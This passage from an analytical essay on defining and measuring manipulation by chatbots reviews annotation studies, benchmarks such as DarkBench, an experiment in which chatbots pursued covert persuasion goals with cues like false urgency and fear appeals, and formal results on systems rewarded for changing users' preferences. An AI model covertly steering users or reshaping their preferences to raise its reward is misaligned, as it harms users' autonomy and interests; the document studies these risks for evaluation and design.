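Two students who always answered "yes" would agree every time without reading a word. Researchers therefore usually report kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

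$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of cases on which people agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree if they answered at random but gave each answer as often as they do now. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The final label was "manipulative" for about 70% of the film dialogues, so two students answering at random at that rate would agree on about 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of them. Pairs of students agreed on roughly 83%, which gives a kappa of (0.83 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.6. The reported figure, from a version of kappa for more than two people, is 0.596, which researchers conventionally call moderate agreement.

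All three students gave the same answer for 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues. They found it harder to say what made a dialogue manipulative. They could choose up to three techniques from a list of 11, and Wang and colleagues kept a technique only if at least two students had chosen it. Of the 2,818 dialogues that a majority called manipulative, 664 were left with no technique. This fits Cohen's view that manipulation is a cluster concept, because people could recognise the cluster while noticing different features of it.

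The list of techniques also shows that labellers can agree with each other without agreeing on what manipulation is. One technique is using charm, emotional appeal or "logical reasoning" to make others lower their defences. Students can learn to apply this label, but a philosopher who contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion would object to including logical reasoning.

Other projects report lower agreement. For *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students labelled conversations among several people, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.429. They found anger and shaming fairly easy to identify, but accusation, denial and feigned innocence difficult. The difficulty may come from missing information rather than differing values. Labellers can't tell whether someone is feigning innocence without knowing whether that person is innocent, and a transcript often doesn't show this.

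*CogManip* (2026) asked people to score 1,680 dialogues for manipulation instead of answering yes or no. Some people's scores ranged from 0 to 120, while others used the scale quite differently, so the paper rescaled each person's scores to have the same average and spread. The rescaled scores had a correlation of 0.459 with an AI judge's scores, which accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the human ones. Rescaling is sensible if people merely use numbers differently. But if someone gave low scores because they thought most of the dialogues were acceptable, rescaling removed a disagreement about manipulation.

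*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models for "dark patterns", designs that steer users against their own intentions. Three people labelled 1,680 responses, and the researchers compared these labels with those of three AI judges. Agreement (kappa) was 0.90 to 0.98 for harmful content, but only 0.42 to 0.56 for "sneaking", where a chatbot changes the meaning of a text it was asked to rephrase. Harmful content, the category with the best agreement, has the least to do with manipulating the user. It includes, for example, an essay in praise of starvation diets that the user asked the chatbot to write.

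Agreement was also fairly good (0.62 to 0.72) for "user retention". Labellers had to say whether the chatbot tried to foster a sense of friendship, for instance when a user asked for encouraging words after a bad day. Two people could agree that the answer was friendly but disagree about whether it was kind or a way to keep a lonely customer. The labellers didn't have to settle that, because Kran and colleagues had already decided that fostering friendship was a dark pattern.

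The AI judges flagged dark patterns at quite different rates. In the same 9,240 conversations, the average rate was 32% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, 43% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 48% with GPT-4o. All three judges gave the lowest rate to the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The choice of judge therefore changed the estimated rate of manipulation more than the choice of best model, and a rule that set a maximum rate would depend on that estimate.

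### Vague instructions or different values

Kappa can be low even when labellers rarely disagree. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), a study of chatbots as writing partners, the kappa for sycophancy was 0.111, largely because the three labellers answered "yes" almost every time. Suppose two people each say "yes" in 95% of cases and agree in 91%. They would agree in 90.5% of cases by chance, so their kappa is only about 0.05.

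When people really do disagree, improving their instructions can help show why. For *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026), annotators looked for dark patterns on the websites of companies that trade in personal data. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.519 at first and 0.737 on a second set of sites, after they had refined their procedure. Vagueness in the original procedure therefore probably caused much of the disagreement. But sharing a procedure doesn't make it neutral. The annotators had to judge whether each interface violated users' "reasonable expectations", and two people can learn to apply the same contestable idea of what is reasonable.

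Another way is to look for groups of people who agree among themselves. Seven students who labelled stories within arguments for *ARGUS* (2026) had an overall kappa of 0.40. When the researchers divided them into two groups by who agreed with whom, the kappas within the groups were 0.50 and 0.61. The researchers concluded that the groups had stable differences of perspective. That is plausible, but sorting people by agreement tends to raise agreement within the groups even if the differences are partly random. The conclusion would be more convincing if the same groups reappeared in a new set of texts.

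*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a study of whether chatbots' answers suit Arabic culture, examined annotators' reasons for their scores on the 50 answers that divided them most. In almost all cases, those who gave the lowest and highest scores both had coherent reasons but applied different, often incompatible criteria for what was appropriate. Clearer instructions could make such annotators give the same score, but only by telling some of them to set aside their own criterion.

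Wang and colleagues noticed that some students set a higher threshold for manipulation than others. They found no notable difference in agreement between men and women, but they did not compare students with different moral or political views. The students were also all in college and fluent in English, so a kappa of 0.596 is weak evidence that a religious conservative in one country and a secular liberal in another would agree. A better test would be to recruit people with differing views on topics such as advertising, family duty and political persuasion, have them all label the same conversations, and check whether their views predicted their labels.

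### Five ways to count the same conversations

The nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants, can be used to compare several criteria for manipulation. The researchers ran one study for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they might rate their support for police use of live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health, they compared two fictitious supplements.

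As a control, about a third of the participants then read cards with one-sided information. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model always had the covert goal of moving the participant towards one side. The researchers also told it to use manipulative cues with half of these participants, and not to deceive or invent misinformation with the rest. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

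The automated judge checked the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, hostility towards an outside group, doubt about one's surroundings, doubt about one's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses with the instruction to use them and 8.8% without it.

The next table shows how many people changed their opinions, with percentages calculated from the published counts. "Strengthened" covers people who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side and moved at least halfway from their starting point to full agreement. "Flipped" covers people who leaned the other way and changed sides.

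| | One-sided cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Adding two measures of action brought the comparisons between the two kinds of chatbot to 12. The instruction to use cues made a statistically significant difference in only three: strengthened opinions in finance, and both changes of opinion in health. In policy, the only subject with cue counts, cues were more than three times as common with the instruction, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly. An evaluator who counted cues would call the instructed chatbot much more manipulative, while one who measured changes in opinion would see almost no difference.

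An evaluator who looks for hidden intent would instead object to every conversation, including those without any cues, because both chatbots always had a covert goal. Participants often didn't notice the bias. Those who discussed policy with the chatbot that had only a covert goal gave the statement that it was balanced and objective an average rating of 3.70 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The results also depend on the baseline. In health, the chatbot with only a covert goal strengthened fewer opinions than the cards did, so its measured influence was negative. But the cards were one-sided, much like the facts the health chatbot selected about the stop-smoking course. Measured against balanced information, the chatbot's influence might have been positive.

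Participants whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the chatbot's side. Other cues, such as hostility towards an outside group and doubt about one's surroundings, were associated with larger changes of belief. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested. Fear and guilt may have put people off, or the chatbot may have used them more on people who were already resisting. Either way, an evaluator can't use the number of fear appeals to estimate how much a chatbot changes people's minds.

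Harm is the hardest criterion to apply here because the researchers could not ethically do participants real harm. They measured changes in belief and behaviour instead. Someone who moved money from the risky fund to the safe one counts as influenced, but whether the move leaves them worse off depends on how the market performs and how much risk they want.

### How reliable the cue counts are

Before using the automated judge, Akbulut and colleagues checked it against human labels. Its accuracy was 94.8% on clear examples labelled by two to five experts. They then collected harder examples, all flagged by an earlier version of the judge, and asked two people to label each one. The judge's accuracy on these examples was only 57.3%.

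The researchers also used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement on a small number of these hard examples. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.15 between experts and the judge, and −0.046, slightly worse than chance, between experts and laypeople. The researchers suggest that the judge has captured a more stable idea of manipulative cues than laypeople have. An alpha of 0.15 is weak support for that, but the examples were difficult by design and included no obviously non-manipulative ones, which would lower agreement even among careful people.

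The definitions are part of the difficulty. An appeal to fear means provoking "excessive" negative emotions by exaggerating or inventing dangers, and hostility towards an outside group includes blaming it "unfairly". Someone who thinks facial recognition threatens democracy may find a grim warning about it proportionate, while someone who thinks it mainly catches criminals may call the same warning fearmongering. Better training could make labellers more consistent, but the trainers would first have to decide how much fear of facial recognition is excessive.

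Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For instance, Indian participants were more likely to act on their opinions about policy and health, even though fewer of them had strengthened those opinions. The comparisons pooled people who had talked to a chatbot with people who had only read the cards, and the policies and payments varied by country. Still, the results show that a safety test in Britain may not predict effects in India. They don't show whether Indian and British people would disagree about which conversations were manipulative, because nobody asked the participants which messages were manipulative.

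### When people know what the chatbot is doing

Covertness can also distinguish conversations that the other criteria treat alike. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment in which 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that identified the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without the interface.

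The result supports the idea that influence often works better when it is hidden. But some of the shift remained, so the result doesn't show that influence has to be hidden. The interface also warned people that the chatbot could be manipulative and explained possible harms, so part of the reduction may come from the warning rather than from knowing the chatbot's aims. Twelve people interviewed before the main experiment often recognised the manipulative intent of an early version of the chatbot without help, because it was so blatant. They evidently still considered it manipulation after noticing it, whereas the hidden-influence definition implies that it no longer was.

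The interface can stop a message from counting as manipulative if the evaluator judges by covertness, but not if the evaluator counts tactics. Counting tactics suits a developer deciding how to train a model, while judging by covertness is more useful for deciding what users should be told.

### Persuasion by facts

Much of chatbots' political influence may involve none of the usual signs of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues cite two large studies from 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*), Hackenburg and colleagues found that the factual richness of a model's responses persuaded people more than personalisation or model size did. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*), Lin and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts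 and evidence.

Persuading someone with accurate and balanced facts is close to a textbook case of rational persuasion. The criteria give different results when some of the facts are wrong, or when all are true but one-sided. Suppose a chatbot calmly gives a voter 20 statistics about crime in support of a candidate, and four of them are false. The message may contain none of the eight cues, because plain factual error isn't one of them. The chatbot also doesn't literally bypass the voter's reasoning, since the voter may weigh the figures carefully. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, which mentions misrepresented information, would probably count the false figures as manipulation. Noggle's early theory would count them only if whoever was responsible for the message thought they were false. Under Tarsney's definition, the false figures deceive the voter, but they manipulate the voter's choice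 only if they tend to move it away from what the voter would endorse after seeing all the evidence.

Suppose all 20 statistics are true, but the chatbot has left out the 20 that favour the other candidate. A fact-checker would find no errors. If the chatbot has announced that it works for the campaign, its intent isn't hidden either, and many people would regard the conversation as ordinary campaigning. If it has presented itself as a neutral guide, the hidden-intent criterion applies, and so does Noggle's norm of relevance if the missing figures matter to the decision. The harm criterion helps little in either case, because the election is largely about whether voters would be worse off for choosing this candidate.

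Counting facts can't settle whether a summary is fair, though it can show people where to look. Most people with opposing politics could agree on which of the 20 figures are false. They would find it harder to agree on which missing figures a fair summary should have included, because that depends on what they think the election is about.

### Rankings that depend on the test

A company might not need to settle on a definition if every reasonable test identified the same models as the worst manipulators. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted nine published tests of persuasion, most of which used a second language model in place of a human listener, and ran them on the same 15 language models. Seven different models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

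The researchers compared the rankings using Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Across the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average was only 0.25. Random error can't explain much of this, because the two halves of each test's items ranked the models similarly. The five tests of rational persuasion agreed moderately well with one another, with an average of 0.56. The three tests of manipulation had an average of 0.03, so a model's rank on one barely predicted its rank on the others. With so few tests, the contrast between the two groups is only suggestive. But Zaman and colleagues had earlier found a similar average for manipulation, 0.055, when they ranked six models by how often each one manipulated in six settings.

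Each of the three manipulation tests roughly matches a different criterion in the philosophical debate. In one, the model is told to convince a listener of a false claim, which corresponds to false belief. In another, it is told to get the listener to say a codeword without noticing, which corresponds to covertness. In the third, it is told to play a con artist who obtains a donation, which corresponds to harm to the listener's interests. The scores can't establish that the criteria themselves are unrelated, because they measure how well a model performs each task when told to, and some models refuse.

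Refusals affected the results a great deal. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to play the codeword game. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs for the false-claim test it corrected the claim instead of defending it. Of its paragraphs that did defend the claim, 91% succeeded, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. Leaving out direct refusals and empty answers raised the average agreement across the eight tests from 0.25 to 0.34, so refusals explain only part of the disagreement.

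Sorting the tests also required a decision about what manipulation is. In one test, the model has to persuade a reluctant listener to agree to a harmless request and can choose from 15 manipulative strategies. Dementaviciute and colleagues classified this as rational persuasion. Someone who judges by the outcome might agree, but El-Sayed and colleagues, who judge by the process, would probably call many of the attempts manipulation. Classifying the test as manipulation would have weakened the contrast between the two groups.

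Whether refusals should count depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A model that declines to deceive people is safer for its ordinary users, so its low score is informative. But a regulator worried about someone removing the model's safeguards needs to know how persuasive it is when it tries. A company could report the low score and a critic the 91%, and both could truthfully say they had measured how good the model is at manipulation.

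## Whether an impossibility theorem applies

A dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend, led to an impossibility theorem. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend. Both sides' figures were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when one group reoffends more often than the other, a tool that is fair in Northpointe's sense must have different error rates for the two groups.

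If the criteria for manipulation conflicted in the same way, a neutral definition would be mathematically impossible, and better philosophy couldn't produce one.

### The fairness theorem

Suppose a tool rates two groups of 100 defendants. In each group, it misses 20% of the people who will reoffend, and its precision, the share of flagged people who do reoffend, is 80%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
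| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged in total | 50 | 20 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B, although the tool is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders. Chouldechova's general formula is

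$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

where *p* is the share of the group who reoffend, PPV is the precision, FNR is the miss rate and FPR is the false-positive rate. If *p* differs between the groups, at least one of the other three numbers has to differ too, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never flags a reoffender. One could raise group B's false-positive rate to 20% by wrongly flagging 16 people instead of 4, but then only half of the people flagged in group B would reoffend. In the data on COMPAS, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

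Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability of reoffending. They considered three conditions. The probabilities must be accurate within each group, so that 30% of the people who score 30% reoffend. Reoffenders must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who don't reoffend. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups reoffend at equal rates.

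The two groups in the table show why. Let *x* be the average score of people who will not reoffend and *y* the average score of those who will. Accurate probabilities must add up to the number of reoffenders in each group, so

$$50x + 50y = 50 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 80x + 20y = 20$$

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means that the tool must predict perfectly who will reoffend. If both groups had 50 reoffenders, the two equations would be identical and would have many solutions. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates. The result holds for human judges as well as for algorithms.

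This is a theorem because the criteria are precise enough to calculate with and the proof covers every possible method of scoring. It matters because people had good reasons to want each criterion. But the proof also assumes there is a correct answer about who reoffended, and ProPublica and Northpointe could use the same records of that. People who disagree about manipulation have no such records, because they disagree about which messages are manipulative.

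Once somebody has defined manipulation, the fairness theorem applies directly to programs that detect it. Suppose a regulator adopts a definition and checks 100 chatbot messages from each of two political parties, and that 50 of one party's messages and 20 of the other's are manipulative under that definition. A detector with the precision and miss rate in the table for both parties would wrongly flag 20% of the first party's non-manipulative messages but only 5% of the second's. The first party could complain of bias even if it had helped to write the definition. So a neutral definition would not guarantee a detector that is neutral in every respect. The theorem does not settle whether anyone can write a neutral definition.

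### When a system can change what people want

The closest work on influence concerns conflicts between different versions of one person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an AI system's choices. The model consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the system, the probability that each action leads to each state, and a reward function that scores every step. The system's task is to maximise the total reward.

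A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, adds a set of "cognitive states" that the person could be in. A cognitive state includes whatever affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. Any state's reward function can be used to score any step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different state. The model can therefore represent, for example, a sober person's view of what a bartender should do when that person is drunk.

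In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he naturally is or returns him to that state. Bob's two cognitive states score the actions as follows:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's score | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob's score | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while converted Bob always wants to see them, even if he stopped believing them. No course of action is best by both sets of scores, so somebody has to choose whose scores to use.

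One natural choice is to score each step by Bob's preferences at the time. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing conspiracy theories scores −100 at first, while Bob still objects, and then 100 twice, for a total of 100. By this measure, the system should convert him. Over two steps, it should leave him alone, because doing nothing scores 20 and showing conspiracy theories scores 0.

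Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their Theorem 1 covers settings with two cognitive states and no randomness, in which one action permanently moves the person from one state to the other. A system that plans far enough ahead and scores each step by the person's preferences at that step will have an incentive to cause this change if it can earn a higher average reward per step afterward than it ever could without the change. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because he recovers when the system stops, but the arithmetic is similar.

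The theorem identifies an incentive only for this way of scoring, and it doesn't classify the influence as manipulation. A tutoring program that gets a bored student to love mathematics could meet the same condition.

### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system, testing them partly on Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing about it. An assistant could motivate him, but he would dislike being a poet once he became one. In the table, Bob starts in his natural state and the system plans at least three steps ahead, except under the myopic objective.

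| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that step | Convert him | Do nothing |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step |
| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the system | Do nothing | Encourage him |
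| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that step, and the system may not alter how they develop | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those he has at that step, with no regard for later ones | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer selects | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection |
| ParetoUD | All those he could have, none of which may rate the result below inaction | Do nothing | Do nothing |

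Recommenders that maximise clicks over time use something like real-time reward. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which is closer to final reward. A chatbot can raise these ratings by flattering the rater.

Judging by initial preferences gives the system no reason to make Bob easier to please. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, the system scores highest by keeping him one. It also makes Derek a poet and keeps him writing, although by then he rates every step at −10.

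Designers also can't solve the problem by adjusting how far ahead a system plans. A system that considers only the next step will show people clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. YouTube tried longer planning partly to avoid this. But longer planning can also make it worthwhile to convert someone like Bob, which lowers reward at first and raises it later.

ParetoUD is the most cautious attempt to avoid taking sides. "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability", the requirement that none of the person's possible preferences rate the system's behaviour below inaction. This resembles a rule that everyone in a room must agree before anyone changes the temperature. Among the policies that meet the UD requirement, the system looks for a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that no other is better by some of the person's possible preferences and worse by none.

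Only inaction passes for Bob. Natural Bob scores three steps of inaction at 30. If the system shows him conspiracy theories even once, he scores the three steps at 10 + 10 − 100 = −80. Converted Bob scores three steps of inaction at −300 and would welcome any change, but natural Bob objects to every change.

The rule selects inaction because inaction is the baseline, and a plan only has to be at least as good as the baseline. Suppose instead that Bob's platform already shows him conspiracy theories at every step and the designer uses that as the baseline. Converted Bob then rates the baseline 300 and a plan that omits conspiracy theories at one step only 100, so the same rule would forbid the system to show him fewer. The rule therefore favours whichever of Bob's possible selves likes the baseline, even though it seems to respect them all equally.

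The comparison of the eight objectives rests on examples and is not a general theorem. Carroll and colleagues describe the examples as existence proofs that each objective can either lead to bad influence or be too cautious. The examples don't rule out a ninth objective that does better. Carroll and colleagues conclude only that a straightforward solution "may not exist", and remark that people often help one another acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count.

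### The same numbers in a different story

Carroll and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on the number of objectives. In their example, Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can do nothing or nudge her to work out, which would energise her. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she is energised she wants them, even for times when she is tired and would object.

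Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, with "tired" in place of "natural" and "nudge" in place of "show conspiracy theories". Many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana, though some would call that paternalistic. But a rule that uses only the scores must treat Bob and Diana alike, so if the two should be treated differently, it will be wrong about at least one of them.

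One could argue that the original scores must be wrong, because if Bob truly hated the idea of conversion, he would have scored it at −1,000, and the system would then have left him alone over three steps. Carroll and colleagues answer that converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and so on without end. Adding up the scores also makes sense only if a point means the same to Bob before and after conversion, which is debatable.

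A better objection is that the numbers leave out whether beliefs are true. Most conspiracy theories are false, whereas exercise does make many people feel better. A definition of manipulation that included the norm of truth, which almost everyone accepts, could distinguish Bob from Diana. Carroll and colleagues agree that their argument partly depends on incomplete descriptions, though they doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant.

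However, adding facts doesn't always help. Suppose a man named Peter grew up in a religious family and has stopped praying. An app's reminders to pray would irritate him while he isn't praying, but if he started again he would want them, even for times when he had lapsed. His scores could be the same as Bob's and Diana's. A devout reader may think Peter is like Diana, and an atheist may think he is like Bob. They could know everything about Peter's life and still disagree, because they disagree about prayer.

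### Why behaviour can't reveal biases

Another formal result concerns the claim that a message exploits someone's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer who knew what a person would do in every situation could work out what that person wants. They model a person as a reward function, which represents the person's wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases.

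Take a smoker who lights a cigarette whenever she can. Here are two explanations:

| | Value of smoking | Value of not smoking | How she chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational smoker | 1 | 0 | Takes the best option | Smokes |
| Anti-rational smoker | −1 | 0 | Takes the worst option | Smokes |

The anti-rational smoker hates smoking and is perfectly bad at getting what she wants. Her behaviour is identical to the rational smoker's, so watching her for longer won't help. The same trick works for any behaviour. If a planner *p* and a reward function *R* together produce some behaviour, then reversing both produces it too:

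$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

Another explanation is that she has no preferences and simply does these things. In fact, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the anti-rational explanation, though absurd, can't be rejected for being too complicated. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both halves of an explanation adds only a few symbols to that program, so in any reasonable programming language the absurd version is about as simple as the sensible one. Some absurd explanations are probably simpler, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. A sensible account of a person has to include how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision, while "she has no preferences and just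 behaves like this" needs only a description of the behaviour.

The smoker's behaviour therefore can't settle whether she has a bias, as the anti-smoking campaigner thinks, or a preference, as the tobacco company thinks. Asking her doesn't avoid the theorem, because her answer is also behaviour, and treating it as sincere and well informed means assuming something about her planner.

Looking inside the person might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against a man whose confident betting suggests a very strong hand. She calls. She may want money and have calculated that her cards are probably better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his manner that he will win. If Alice were a computer program, we might find out which by reading her code, if a variable labelled "probability of winning" really represented that probability. Finding the corresponding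 parts of a human brain is much harder.

Choosing between the explanations requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Exploitation of biases therefore can't be defined by observation alone. But the theorem doesn't imply that the assumptions have to be controversial. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share many assumptions. Nobody seriously proposes that smokers are anti-rational. The campaigner and the tobacco company have a much narrower disagreement about how much weight the smoker's future health should have in her decisions now.

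In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such theorems, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) classify the fairness theorem as a trade-off, in which one can't have everything one wants. They classify the limits on inferring preferences as a problem of indistinguishability, in which different causes produce the same data. The argument about Bob and Diana is of this second kind. An assumption that everybody shares can solve such a problem, but no amount of agreement will give the two groups of defendants equal precision, equal miss rates and equal false-positive rates.

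### Whether silence is enough

Doing nothing is usually the easiest way to obey several prohibitions at once. A health chatbot that never mentions smoking does not bypass a smoker's reasoning, exploit a bias or cause any harm that the smoker would have avoided without the chatbot. If silence always satisfied every criterion, no one could prove that the criteria conflict. Courts can likewise avoid the fairness theorem by not scoring defendants.

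But silence can be manipulative. If a tobacco company ran the health chatbot and trained it never to mention the stop-smoking course, the silence would serve a hidden purpose and leave out a relevant fact, like the charity appeal that omitted the overheads.

Silence may also count as overriding a person's preferences under a formal definition that Armstrong and Mindermann sketch in an appendix. They say that a system "overrides" a person's preferences when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour gets them much less of what they want than they could have had. They intend this to separate manipulative advertisements from informative ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smoker would achieve 10 points by her own standards if she were perfectly rational, and achieves 4 when the chatbot leaves her alone. Leaving her alone then leaves her 6 points short, which may count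 as overriding her preferences. Taking control of her mind and making her perfectly rational would leave no shortfall, so it would not count. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge the problem and say that their formalism does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

In other situations silence isn't an option. A surgeon has to describe the risk of an operation. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients would accept the operation and 20 would refuse it however she described the risk, and the other 20 would accept only if she gave the survival rate rather than the death rate. Then 80 patients accept if she gives the survival rate and 60 if she gives the death rate. If she tosses a coin for each patient to decide which rate to give, about 70 accept. None of these figures is the number who would accept without influence, because patients who haven't heard the risk can't make an informed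 decision.

This comes close to a small impossibility theorem. If any of the surgeon's patients are sensitive to wording, she can't inform them all without her choice of words affecting what some of them decide.

That doesn't excuse deliberate framing, any more than the crowding on the train excused Jones's push in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example. The surgeon's words will inevitably sway some patients, but she doesn't have to choose them for that purpose. She could toss the coin, or give both figures and check that the patient understands they describe the same risk. Her case proves that speech without influence is impossible, but hardly any definition of manipulation requires such speech. The rule that counts all *intentional* influence as manipulation would let her toss the coin, as long as she only wanted to inform the patient. But it would still forbid informing patients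 with the intention of changing their beliefs, which is normally why people inform others.

### What the definitions imply for the smoker

The next table lists the verdicts on the health chatbot's four messages, assuming that the stop-smoking course is safe, moderately priced and reasonably effective, and that the chatbot sends the messages intentionally.

| Is it manipulation? | Balanced statistics | Frightening story | False deadline | Selected facts, undisclosed fee |
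|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | No | Yes | If she has to know about the fee or the selection |
| Literally bypassed reason | No | No | No | No |
| Noggle's norms, applied objectively | No | If it frightens her too much | Yes | Yes |
| Klenk's carelessness | If sent only to win sign-ups | If sent only to win sign-ups | Yes | Probably |
| All intentional influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
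| Crossing a Markov blanket | No | No | No | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | No | Probably | Yes | If a lopsided picture is "faulty" |
| Tarsney | No | If it moves her away from what she would endorse | If it moves her away from what she would endorse | If it moves her away from what she would endorse |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No | No | No | No |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | No | Disputable | Yes | Probably |

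The definitions disagree, particularly about the frightening story, but that doesn't mean the requirements are incompatible. If one road sign limits cars to 50 kilometres an hour and another limits them to 30, a driver can obey both by driving at 30. The signs would be incompatible if one set a maximum of 30 and the other a minimum of 40, because no speed would satisfy both.

A developer who uses the definitions as prohibitions can obey most of them at once. A chatbot that sends the smoker the balanced statistics in order to inform complies with every definition in the table except the one that counts all intentional influence as manipulation. This is an ordinary case, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a risk score can meet all of their fairness conditions only in the special cases.

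The conflict appears when the system must also be useful to some minimum degree. The rule against all intentional influence would stop a tutor from teaching. If both of Bob's possible selves must approve, his system can't do anything for either of them. A chatbot that avoided everything any philosopher has called manipulation might also have to stop answering simple questions. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* points out that people often accept what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, so a broad definition of bypassed rationality covers ordinary testimony. It would cover a chatbot telling a traveller which platform to go to.

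A regulator has a harder task than a cautious developer because it needs to punish manipulation and nothing else. It can't satisfy two definitions if one counts the frightening story as manipulation and the other doesn't. This contradiction is trivial, because it shows only that the definitions can't both be exactly right, and one of them could still be.

### Combining several criteria

A deeper theorem does apply to one sort of definition. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can turn voters' rankings of three or more options into a single consistent ranking while meeting four modest conditions. The rule must work for any combination of rankings. If every voter puts one option above another, the result must too. The order of two options in the result must depend only on how voters order those two. And no single voter's ranking may always decide the result.

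The voters don't have to be people. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), for example, applies the theorem to the various social influences from which one person builds preferences. They could also be criteria for manipulation. Cohen's cluster account suggests that influences can be more or less manipulative depending on several features, and somebody might try to rank messages by combining the rankings for each feature. Suppose the rankings, from most to least manipulative, are these:

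- **Covertness:** selected facts, false deadline, frightening story.
- **Pressure:** false deadline, frightening story, selected facts.
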